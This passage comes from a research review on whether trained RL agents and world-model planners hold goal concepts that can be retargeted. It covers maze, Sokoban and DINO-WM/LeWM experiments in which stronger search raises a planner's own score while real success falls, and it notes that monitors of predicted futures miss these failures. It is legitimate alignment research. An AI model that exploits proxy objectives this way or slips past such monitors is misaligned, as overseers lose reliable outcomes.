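The tendency to move toward the top-right corner doesn't depend on cheese. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a maze-trained network kept moving toward the top right even without an explicit goal. But "go to the top right" is too simple a description of the cheese network. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) tested it in a maze with no inner walls and no cheese, and the mouse headed for the top-right corner when near an edge but showed no clear preference in the middle.

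The same tests show that a network can represent a concept almost perfectly and make little use of it. Given enough activations, probes could detect whether the maze contained cheese. They were perfectly accurate in most layers and about 90% accurate at the network's output. But adding cheese changed the mouse's behavior only when the mouse was near it. The cheese's effect on the later layers was largest when the mouse was next to it and had mostly faded about four squares away along the diagonal. A planner built around a cheese probe would therefore optimize something that the network represents everywhere in the maze but that affects its behavior only at close range.

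### Networks with more than one target

Mini and colleagues were lucky to find channels that tracked one object so clearly. Researchers later trained a smaller network on Heist, a related game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before reaching a gem. In this network, the same channels responded to all the targets, at different strengths that changed as the player collected the keys.

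Even in mazes without locks, where the player could take any object first, it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key in 94% of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52%. Again, the edit may have changed a belief rather than a goal. Activations in this network normally rise as the player completes each stage, so adding a constant may make the network act as though it had already collected the blue key.

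*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a more direct attempt at Wentworth's idea, on an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The experimenter trained probes to predict which goal the agent might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation, because the situation usually made it obvious what to do next. Editing the agent's activations along the directions found by the probes did not make it pursue other goals.

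*Searching for Goals*, a longer account of the same project, describes a different method that worked better. The experimenter retrained a copy of the agent with a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to perform as well as the retrained copy. This falls short of retargeting, because each new goal requires a round of retraining. The experimenter concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and showed no sign of a general planner that could be given a new goal.

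### A variant that would test for exploitation

A proposed variant of the maze experiment, whose results are unknown, keeps the network, replaces the edit with a search, and adds objects that resemble cheese. Touching one of these objects earns no reward and doesn't end the run, so the network learns nothing new during the test.

The objective would be a probe on the network's activations, which should predict whether the mouse is one step away from cheese. A probe for whether the maze contains cheese would be useless, because its correct answer is the same wherever the mouse goes. A probe for whether the mouse is on the cheese wouldn't work either, because reaching the cheese ended every training run, so the network never had to act on a picture of that. The experimenter would train the probe on ordinary mazes without lookalikes. This looks feasible, since *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*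 reports that a probe could predict the distance between mouse and cheese very accurately from the layer that contains the eleven cheese channels. The Craftax result suggests adding a second probe that takes only the picture as input. If both probes mistake the same objects for cheese, the mistake may have little to do with the network's own concept.

An ordinary program would generate random paths, use the true simulator to produce the picture at the end of each, run that picture through the network, and choose the path with the highest probe reading. The experimenter would repeat this with more and more paths, each time checking the simulator's record to see whether the object beside the mouse was real cheese.

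Suppose a random path ends beside real cheese one time in 10, beside a higher-scoring lookalike one time in 100, and otherwise beside neither. A single path finds cheese 10% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of 10 paths finds it 59% of the time, and picking from 23 paths finds it about 73% of the time, which is the peak. Picking from 100 paths finds cheese only 37% of the time, and picking from 1,000 almost never does, because the paths nearly always include one that ends beside a lookalike. If every lookalike scored below real cheese, more search would keep helping until the planner found cheese every time.

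The choice of lookalikes could decide the result in advance. If an experimenter tried hundreds of objects and kept one that the probe scored above cheese, the experimenter would already have found the probe's error, and the search would only have to select that object. It would be fairer to fix the set beforehand, for example by using every combination of a few shapes and colors.

Several experiments already use objects like these. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes containing both cheese and a dish. It also describes an earlier environment in which agents learned to reach a yellow diamond and then faced a red diamond and a yellow diagonal line. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then placed them in mazes with two objects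 and recorded which one they reached first. Shape usually affected the choice more than color did, and preferences from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different goal. The researchers also gave each object a single score, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

The same method could rank the cheese lookalikes by how strongly they attract the unedited mouse. If the probe scores a yellow triangle above cheese but the mouse prefers cheese, the probe is a poor guide to what drives the network. If the mouse also prefers the triangle, the network's own concept is more likely at fault. An object can also attract an agent for some other reason. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in their grids, the language model picked it up in 17% of runs, even though the prompt explained what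 keys were for.

Mazes of this size would still be a fairly easy test. A 13 by 13 maze has only 97 open squares, so a search soon tries them all, and further search adds nothing. Turner worries about plans to build something that activates the concept more strongly than the real thing does. To make such plans possible, the experimenter could let the mouse carry objects. Five different objects can occupy 97 squares in more than 7 billion ways, and some arrangements might activate the probe more strongly than any piece of cheese. Most arrangements would also be unlike anything in the network's training, and its concept is least likely to be reliable in such cases.

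Even then, the search would be a program outside the network. The variant could show whether the network's concept of cheese stays accurate when something optimizes for it, but not what would happen if the network's own planning did the optimizing. Testing that would require a network that plans, as some trained on the puzzle game Sokoban do.

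## A Sokoban network whose plans can be read

A network that plays Sokoban is among the best understood of those that seem to plan ahead. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the original version on 10 by 10 levels with four boxes. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good results but provides no model of the game's rules and no search program. The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels and outperformed several networks whose designs imitated planning algorithms. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

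A planner would benefit from extra time, but other kinds of program might too. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post about a replica built by the research group FAR AI, asked whether the replica used the time to search or only to analyze the current position more deeply. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of this question in *Interpreting learned search* by tracing the computation through the replica's weights. They published a revised account in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

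### How the network builds a plan

The replica has 1.29 million parameters and three main layers, each of which runs three times per move. Like the maze network, it has channels whose positions correspond to squares of the level. The maze network doesn't carry activations over from one move to the next, but the replica does, so it can keep working on a plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues labeled 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*, which store future moves. Strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. An observer can read a box's planned route by starting at the box and following the directions from square to square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and other, long-term channels cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. If one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it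 later going down, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

To check that the plan depends on these channels, the researchers erased the information they had carried over from earlier moves. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut the share by only 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

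The network builds routes with *plan-extension kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights that determines how activations in one channel affect nearby positions in another. At the start of a level, the network activates short path fragments at the boxes and targets. One set of kernels extends the fragments forward from the boxes, and another extends them backward from the targets. For example, if the plan pushes a box right from one square, the forward kernels activate "box right" on the next square to the right. Weaker kernels add turns. When a forward fragment meets a backward one, the box has a complete route. The kernels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model, although training never rewarded the network for predicting what a push would do.

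If two directions compete on the same square, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger remains active. When the researchers cut the connections between two directions, both routes stayed active.

The network drops routes that are blocked by obstacles. In one 20 by 20 level, the route extending from the target reached a junction and went straight, because the kernels that extend routes straight are stronger than those that turn them. It then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The network assigns negative values to wall squares, and the kernels that had extended the route spread those values back along it. As the route weakened, the turn at the junction became the stronger option, and a new route grew from there until it met the one coming from the box.

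When the researchers forced the negative values near the dead end to be positive, this no longer happened, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases, taken from 512 levels, where a negative value had preceded a sharp weakening of the plan next to it. The edit stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also help the network choose between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

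Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, so the algorithm is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It may still depend on this type of network and on Sokoban.

### Whether this is search

FAR AI's view of the network changed as its analysis improved. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) concluded with low confidence that the network did not search. It found a plan that improved over time, but no competing plans with values attached. The later work found competing routes, whose activation strengths help determine which one survives. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal.

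The network compares possible plans before it acts, so it has an internal search. But it compares pieces of routes and handles each box separately, and the researchers found no unified representation of the board that a plan would lead to. A planner of the kind Wentworth had in mind could apply its diamond concept to a predicted future, but this network seems to have no complete predicted future to apply a concept to.

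The network also ranks routes differently than its training reward would, since that reward includes a penalty for every move. The researchers wrote two partial routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. It appears to favor whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one.

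One part of self-exploitation is an internal criterion that matches the reward in training but not elsewhere. Here, though, the experimenters created the unusual situation. The network's search did not find it, and the box still reached a target.

### Edits that change the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design. One of their probes used the 32 activations at a square in one layer to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the original observation. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes that grew from both the boxes and the targets.

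Bush and colleagues then designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probes' directions to the network's activations at a few squares to steer the agent toward the longer option. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way.

| What the researchers edited | What counted as success | Success rate | Source |
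|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | A different move, as intended | 99.7% | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 |
| Box-movement channels | A different move, as intended | 86.3% | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 |
| Agent-movement channels | A different move, as intended | 53.2% | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 |
| Agent's path, using a probe | Solving the level by the longer path | 90.1–98.8%, depending on the layer | Bush and colleagues |
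| Box's route, using a probe | Solving the level by the longer route | 56.2–80.6%, depending on the layer | Bush and colleagues |
| Next box to move, using a probe | A matching change in the agent's action | 5.5% | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |
| Next target to fill, using a probe | A matching change in the agent's action | 4.6% | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 |

Random directions of similar size made the agent take the longer path in 28–34% of levels and the longer box route in 4–32%, so the probes' directions had a real effect. The figures for the channels are somewhat generous, because they count a success if the researchers could induce any alternative move. A box-direction probe from 2024 scored 82.5% by that standard but averaged 49.3% over all attempted directions, partly because the edits rarely made the network push a box where it would obviously get stuck.

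Most of the successful edits changed the route or the next move but not the goal. When the 2024 study stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. If the edit had given the network a new goal, we would not expect it to return to the old one.

The attempt to change the next target is the closest to retargeting, and it mostly failed, scoring 13.2% even on the more generous measure. But this is weak evidence that nobody can redirect the network to another target. The probe was much less accurate than the one for box directions, and the researchers edited only one square at a time, which left contradictory information elsewhere. Even a perfect edit would only have changed the order in which the agent filled targets. None of the edits in the table gave the network a new kind of goal.

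### Thinking time as search strength

In a *thinking step*, the network receives the same position again without making its chosen move. Experimenters can therefore vary how long the network searches without retraining it or changing the level. Six thinking steps raised the replica's solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. It already solved 99.3% of easy levels.

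The plan itself also improves with thinking time. When Bush and colleagues gave their network five thinking steps, or 15 extra runs through its layers, their probes predicted its later moves more accurately as the runs went on. Among snapshots from early in training, those whose plans the probes could read more accurately tended to gain more from thinking time. When the replica lacked the extra time it needed to solve a level, it tended to push the first box onto a target about four moves too early, before it had a plan for the rest.

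Each kernel reaches only one square away, so the network needs many runs to connect a long route. More thinking steps let it extend routes and recover from dead ends, but may not greatly increase the number of routes it compares. The optimizer's curse may therefore grow much more slowly with thinking time than with the number of candidates in a best-of-n search.

The network also searches when it is given no thinking steps. The agent often walks in a circle before touching a box, and its plan improves faster during these detours than at comparable moments in other levels. With six thinking steps, about 75% of the early detours disappeared. An experimenter who ignored the detours would underestimate how much the network searches by default.

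Beyond 16 thinking steps, the solve rate drops slightly. The replica solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. This doesn't show that the network was exploiting its own concepts, because it was pursuing its original goal and nobody had shown that an internal score kept rising as the results got worse. Very long computation may simply disrupt its activations. A test of a retargeted network would therefore need a matching run with the original goal.

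Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory can also strengthen the search. On large levels, routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 let the replica solve a 40 by 40 version of a level that it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. With a factor of 1.4, its plan got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic. More computation or stronger signals count as harder search only if they make the network better at reaching some goal.

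### What retargeting would mean here

The network receives the target squares as part of the picture, so an experimenter can send the boxes somewhere else by drawing the targets in different places. This changes the input but not the network's goal. An experimenter could also edit the eight channels inside the network that mostly mark targets. Writing a high value there at an empty square might make the network push a box to it, but as with the maze network's cheese channels, the edit might change the network's belief about where the targets are rather than its goal.

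If the new goal were instead to line up all four boxes in a row, many arrangements would satisfy it. There would be no single square from which to extend a route backward, and whether a box was in the right place would depend on the other three. The known kernels extend routes for individual boxes and for the agent. They also tend to extend these routes toward boxes and targets rather than in every direction, which could mislead the search under another goal. Nobody has found a part of the network where "in a row", or an arbitrary concept, could be substituted for "on a target".

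A simpler network from the same line of research has a similar limitation. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that learned to mark dead ends and spread the marks back through the maze until only the path between two points remained unmarked. It can connect any two points, so it is technically a learned optimizer, but this is the only kind of goal it can take. The Sokoban network's search is richer, but its range of possible goals may be almost as narrow.

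An experimenter could avoid this obstacle by testing the concept that the search already uses. The test levels would include decoy squares in colors close to the target color, and the simulator would count only boxes on real targets. If longer thinking led the network to put more boxes on decoys and fewer on targets, its search would be exploiting its own concept. However, each target is a single colored pixel, so the result would be weak evidence about concepts as complex as "diamond".

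A null result from a retargeted network would be harder to interpret. Suppose an experimenter connects a probe for "boxes in a row" to the target channels, increases the thinking time, and never sees the true outcome get worse. The search may be unable to use the new goal, in which case it would find no exploits even if the concept were badly flawed. The experimenter therefore has to show that more thinking time raises the concept score.

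To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the 4.7 points seen on medium levels with the original goal, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 1,200 levels at each setting. The standard set of medium validation levels has 50,000. If the concept score stays flat in a test of that size, the experimenter should try a simpler goal, such as putting a box on a particular unmarked square. If thinking time helps with the square but not with the row, the search still works but can't use the row concept. A steady or improving true outcome counts in the concept's favor only if the score for the row rises with thinking time.

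## Planning toward a goal inside a learned world model

Engineers can write the search themselves and use a network trained only to predict the results of actions, so they don't have to find and redirect a learned search. The program keeps the action sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, as measured in the network's own representation. It accepts any goal that an engineer can express in that representation. Experimenters can also make it search as much as they like and check the results in a simulator.

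### From a goal image to a plan

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a planner of this kind in *DINO-WM*. Its encoder is DINOv2, an existing vision network trained on a large collection of images. The encoder divides a camera image into 196 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Zhou and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a second network, the predictor, on recordings of agents moving around. The predictor takes the encodings of recent images and the agent's actions, and predicts the encoding of the next image. Training used no rewards and no information about the planner's later tasks.

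To set a task, the experimenter supplies an image of the desired result, such as the agent standing at a particular spot. The cost of a plan is

C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

where z_g is the encoding of the goal image and ẑ is the predicted encoding of the scene at the end of the plan. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost, which is the same as maximizing a concept score of −C.

LeWorldModel, or LeWM, uses the same cost function but learns its encoder from scratch. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained the encoder and predictor together, with 15 million parameters in total. Training them together risks producing an encoder that gives every image the same encoding, since that would make prediction trivially easy. They prevented this by adding a second training objective that pushes the encodings to spread out like draws from a normal distribution. LeWM encodes a whole image as only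 192 numbers and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

Both planners search with the *cross-entropy method*. The program draws 300 random action sequences, predicts the result of each, and calculates the mean and spread of the 30 with the lowest cost. It then draws 300 new sequences around that mean and repeats the process, for 30 iterations in total. The final plan is the last mean. This search is much stronger than picking the best of 9,000 random sequences, even though it evaluates the same number, because each iteration samples near the best sequences from the previous one.

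A goal image rules out one version of the exploit Turner described, in which the winning plan produces objects that activate the diamond concept more strongly than diamonds do. The distance between a scene's encoding and the goal's can't go below 0, so no scene can match the goal image better than the goal scene itself. The planner can still go wrong if the predictor forecasts the goal scene for a plan that leads to a different scene, or if the encoder gives nearly the same encoding to two scenes that differ in an important way. When the goal is too far away to reach with one plan, the distance between encodings may not measure progress well.

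### Executing the plan after every iteration

Benchmarks usually record only whether the agent reaches the goal. To see how further planning iterations affect success, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every iteration, restarting the simulator from the same state each time. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a spot in another room. On 148 such problems, DINO-WM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. With 60 iterations, the success rate was 28%. On one problem, the plan after 10 iterations reached the goal, but the plan after 30 left the agent on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicted that it would arrive.

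This fits the definition of self-exploitation because harder search improved the planner's own score and made the true outcome worse. With LeWM, success fell much less, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door. Choosing the best of 30 iterations after the fact could account for part of such small declines.

Tian and colleagues also took the problems that a planner solved at some iteration and measured the share that its final plan failed to solve, which they call the *adversarial rate*. They measured it for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, including a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second search method, MPPI. MPPI also samples many action sequences, but averages them with weights that fall exponentially as the cost rises.

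| Adversarial rate | Task | Search method | World model | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 |
| 52% | Wall | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 |
| 47% | Reacher | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 64 of 137 |
| 32% | Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 |
| 17% | Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 25 of 151 |
| 16% | Cube | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 25 of 152 |
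| 14% | Wall | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 |
| 8% | PushT | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 15 of 178 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | LeWM | 12 of 165 |
| 7% | TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 13 of 185 |
| 6% | PushT | Cross-entropy | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 |
| 0% | PushT | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 |
| 0% | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A theorem guarantees that imperfect models misrank some policies when the set of policies is rich enough. The results show that ordinary planners often find such errors, though not on every task.

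The adversarial rate can overstate the harm done by extra search. If plans switch between success and failure across iterations, the planner will solve more problems at least once than it solves at any single iteration. On Cube, the cross-entropy planner solved 152 of 200 problems at least once, but only about 136 at its best iteration and 127 at its last. The adversarial rate counts the 25 problems that were solved at some iteration but not at the last, yet stopping at the best iteration would have saved only about nine. Extra search did real harm on Wall, where the planner solved about 83 problems at its best iteration and 58 at its last.

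The kind of extra search also matters. Doubling the number of iterations made the Wall results worse, but tripling the number of candidates per iteration left them about the same, at 45%. An experimenter who had increased only the number of candidates would have missed the decline.

The standard test conditions can also hide the problem. In the released Wall benchmark, each search stops after 10 iterations, just before the results start to get worse, and the agent can then look around and plan again. Under those conditions, the planner in Tian and colleagues' experiments solved 88% of problems by its second plan. Zhou and colleagues had reported 96% with replanning and 74% without it. Replanning is reasonable for a robot in a maze, but it helps only if the first plan hasn't done anything irreversible.

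### Failing plans look normal to the model

If a score could identify exploits as suspicious, the planner could discard them. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that the planner had solved at an earlier iteration, comparing later plans that still worked with later plans that failed. They measured how often a score ranked a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other measures of unfamiliarity reached 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube.

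These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted result looks like the goal, and the goal is an ordinary scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted final states as close to the training data as real images were. On Cube, 95% of the failing plans did. Monitoring an AI's predicted futures for anything unusual would therefore miss this kind of failure.

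On Wall, some failing plans used larger movements than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range seen in training reduced the adversarial rate there from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the same limit left the rate at 16%. The individual actions in those plans were normal, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

### The error behind the Wall failures

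A plan can fail because the model predicted the wrong scene, or because it predicted the right scene but gave it too small a distance to the goal. Encoding the real final image and measuring its distance to the goal can distinguish the two cases. *PhyLatent* (2026) uses this comparison to analyze individual failures on Cube.

On Wall, the distance calculated from the real final image fell until iteration 11 and then rose. The encoder and the cost would have correctly rejected the later plans if they had received the real results instead of the predicted ones.

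Tian and colleagues traced the bad predictions to a mistake in the training data. DINO-WM learned the Wall task from images and records of the agent's position. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the position records. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action would change the agent's position. In the failing plans, the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

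After further training on corrected positions, the planner's adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, and its final success rate rose from 39% to 82%. On a subset of 50 problems, the success rate was 84% after training with the corrected labels and 42% after the same amount of extra training with the original ones. The correction left the image encoder unchanged, so this is strong evidence that the search was exploiting the dynamics and not the representation of the goal.

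The Wall result therefore shows that a planner can fail under strong search even when it judges real outcomes correctly. An AI with a perfect concept of diamonds could have the same problem if it were wrong about what its actions do. But the result gives little support to the more specific worry that strong search will find non-diamonds that fit the AI's concept of diamonds. The cause of the other high adversarial rates is less certain because Tian and colleagues investigated only Wall in this detail. On Cube, the distance calculated from real images also stopped improving while the predicted cost fell, which again suggests that the errors are in the learned dynamics.

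The mislabeled positions were easy to miss because the model's average error on held-out data looked normal. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains how this can happen. Training rewards accurate predictions of recorded events, but a planner must compare many action sequences that nobody recorded. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that repeated optimization concentrates on sequences where the model's errors are favorable, even if such errors are rare in the data. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, recalibrating LeWM on TwoRoom cut its held-out error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

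To measure how the errors grew during the search, they also executed 50 of the candidates from an iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was also present in their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% was, so more than half of what the planner was selecting for was error. As with normally distributed noise, an average of 44% should slow the planner's progress without reversing it. The average probably includes some problems where a lower predicted cost went with a higher true one.

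### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also improved the planner without correcting the labels, using a *round-trip check*. A plan consists of actions and the states that the model predicts will follow from them. These can be inconsistent, as when the plan calls for a large push but the model predicts a small movement. The check uses a small network to infer the actions that should connect each pair of consecutive predicted states, and penalizes plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones.

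The world models they studied predict one state for every block of five actions. Many blocks lead from one state to the same next state. For example, moving right and then up has the same result as moving up and then right, if nothing is in the way. One can therefore infer the total movement from the two states, but not the individual actions. On TwoRoom, a network trained to infer the total movement explained 96% of the variance in total movement on held-out data, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

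For a plan with H blocks, the penalty is

r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s_t‖²,

where s_t is the sum of the actions in block t and g is the small network's estimate of that sum from the predicted states before and after the block. The planner then minimizes

C + β · (σ_C / σ_r) · r.

Here σ_C and σ_r are the standard deviations of the cost and the penalty among the current candidates. Their ratio puts the cost and the penalty on the same scale, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

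With the check, the success rate after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and the adversarial rate on Wall fell to 10%. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, success rose from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two cases the researchers measured. Penalizing disagreement among five predictors, a more common remedy, reached only 61% on Wall.

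The check brought no significant gain for planners that rarely lost problems, and success was sometimes lower with it. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, JEPA-WM's success rate was 67% without the check and 52% with it. The check compares a plan only with the model's own predictions, so it can't detect an error that leaves the plan consistent with those predictions. It also doesn't test whether the goal is right.

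If the planner searches long enough, it may also find plans that get around the check, since the penalty is part of the score it optimizes. With the check, success on Wall was 76% after 30 iterations but 65% after 60. The difference is about 16 problems out of 148, so it is only suggestive. On Cube, success didn't fall with the longer search.

### When the distance to the goal misleads

In other experiments, the model predicted well but the planner's cost function was flawed. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, reproduced LeWM on TwoRoom. The model's error 75 steps ahead was only 0.189 times the error from assuming that nothing would change, and the planner used predictions at most 25 steps ahead. But the cost, which was the squared distance between encodings, had a correlation of only 0.426 with the agent's true distance from the goal. It stopped rising at a true distance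 of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so an agent far from the goal could lower its cost by moving farther away.

In *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, Jang and Ryoo (2026) kept LeWM's encoder, predictor and search method and changed only how the planner measured distance. The training objective that keeps LeWM's encodings spread out also adds variation in directions that carry no useful information, and the usual distance measure counts all 192 directions equally. Jang and Ryoo fitted a linear model of how encodings change over time, then measured distance only along the directions it could predict best. Success rose from 60% to 96.7% in a harder version of TwoRoom and from 42% to 96.7% in one of the maze tasks. It improved little in tasks that involved pushing a block, moving a cube or positioning a robot arm.

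These results show that distance in a learned representation can be a poor objective, but not because of the fault Turner had in mind. The distance is still 0 at the goal, but the planner can't look far enough ahead to find the goal, and following the distance doesn't lead it there. A longer lookahead with accurate predictions should reduce this problem, whereas exploitation gets worse as search gets stronger. Finding out whether the planner also exploits the faulty distance would require carrying out its plans after every iteration, as Tian and colleagues did.

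The experimenter could also carry out 128 candidates from the final iteration, as *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) does, and let the planner choose again using the encodings of the real results. If the new choice is nearly the best available, the original mistake was in the predictions. Otherwise, it was in the objective. Repeating this at each iteration would show whether harder search mainly increases mistakes in the predictions or in the objective.

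### Accurate probes and poor plans

Probe accuracy, the obvious measure of whether a network has a concept, is a poor predictor of how well a planner will do. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of LeWM to plan on PushT, some with extra training tasks such as inferring which action connected two states. They excluded a version whose encodings had collapsed to nearly the same value. Among the other four, the accuracy of probes for the state, the action and the action needed to reach the goal differed by at most 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the planners' success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

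The planner uses the distance between encodings, not a probe, and two networks can contain the same information but arrange it differently. Suppose the block's position affects only two of the 192 numbers in an encoding, and the other 190 depend on irrelevant details. A probe can find the two useful numbers and ignore the rest, but the distance will depend mostly on the other 190.

Wang and colleagues measured this directly by ranking 64 random plans by predicted cost and by real results. The rank correlation was 0.28 for ordinary LeWM and between 0.41 and 0.42 for the versions with extra training. The difference in correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a correlation of 0.420 succeeded 64% of the time, while the one with 0.412 succeeded 92.7% of the time.

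The correlation also weakened as the search progressed. For ordinary LeWM, it fell from 0.40 among the random plans at the start to 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the best plans at the end. Exploitation could explain this drop, but so could the similarity of the remaining plans. By the end, their real results differ so little that small errors are enough to change their ranking. A planner that had found 30 equally good plans would also have a correlation near zero.

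The 43-point gap in success was measured after one pass through the training data, with one training run per version. After ten passes, the best version reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the published result for ordinary LeWM. The experiment still shows that probes can fail to detect a large difference between planners, but the difference may often shrink with more training.

In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) found that making probes much more accurate didn't help by itself. In one of their tasks, a robot stacks cubes and has to get its hand within 2 cm of the right position. A linear probe on LeWM's encodings misjudged the hand's position by a median of 3.2 cm. Training the model to represent the hand more precisely cut this error to 0.14 cm but didn't significantly change the success rate (−1.3 points). Training it to represent both the hand and the cube raised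 success by 5 points, from a baseline of 30.1%.

A retargeted planner might maximize the probe's reading itself, so a comparison in which the probe supplies the planner's objective is more relevant. Singh made such a comparison on TwoRoom, where distances calculated from a position probe had a correlation of 0.99 with true distances. Singh also trained a small network to estimate how many frames of recorded video separate two scenes. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.82 with true distances, but planning with them worked better because the planner needed to know how hard a place was to reach. The estimates were 24% higher when the route crossed the dividing wall, which reflects the detour through the door.

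These experiments show that a probe's accuracy on recorded scenes is weak evidence of how well it guides even an ordinary search. None of them tested whether more search causes an accurate probe to fail.

### A sentence as the goal

A goal image shows only one of the many scenes that a concept such as "diamond" covers. The planner in *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to pursuing a concept, because its goal is a sentence. It uses an existing video-retrieval network that turns videos and written descriptions into vectors (lists of numbers), which point in similar directions when a video fits a description. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a robot's actions, the vector of the resulting video. The planner then picks the actions whose predicted vector best matches the instruction's vector.

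The researchers tested the planner in simulated scenes, each with four cubes and three printed pictures. An instruction could identify a picture by a fact about what it showed, so placing the cube correctly required some general knowledge. The planner solved 87% of 288 tasks with new pictures and instructions, while ten robot-control models that the researchers had trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. The planner's score fell to 73% when its goal was the whole instruction instead of separate picking and placing parts.

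When Li and colleagues replaced the predicted videos with real ones, the success rate rose only to 93%, so the predicted videos worked nearly as well. The choice of retrieval network mattered much more. With real videos, success was 33% using a smaller network from the same family and 0% using a different kind of video encoder. Since the dynamics were perfect in these tests, the drop must have come from how the networks represented the videos and the instructions.

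The search was very weak. The planner compared just 12 candidates at a time, all motions from the demonstrations, and one was always suitable for the task, so picking at random would have succeeded about 8% of the time. If one random plan in 1,000 were a trap, a set of 12 would include one only 1.2% of the time, and recordings of a robot competently moving cubes are even less likely to contain traps. The 87% result shows that the sentence can identify the right plan among sensible ones, but not that it would remain a good objective under strong optimization.

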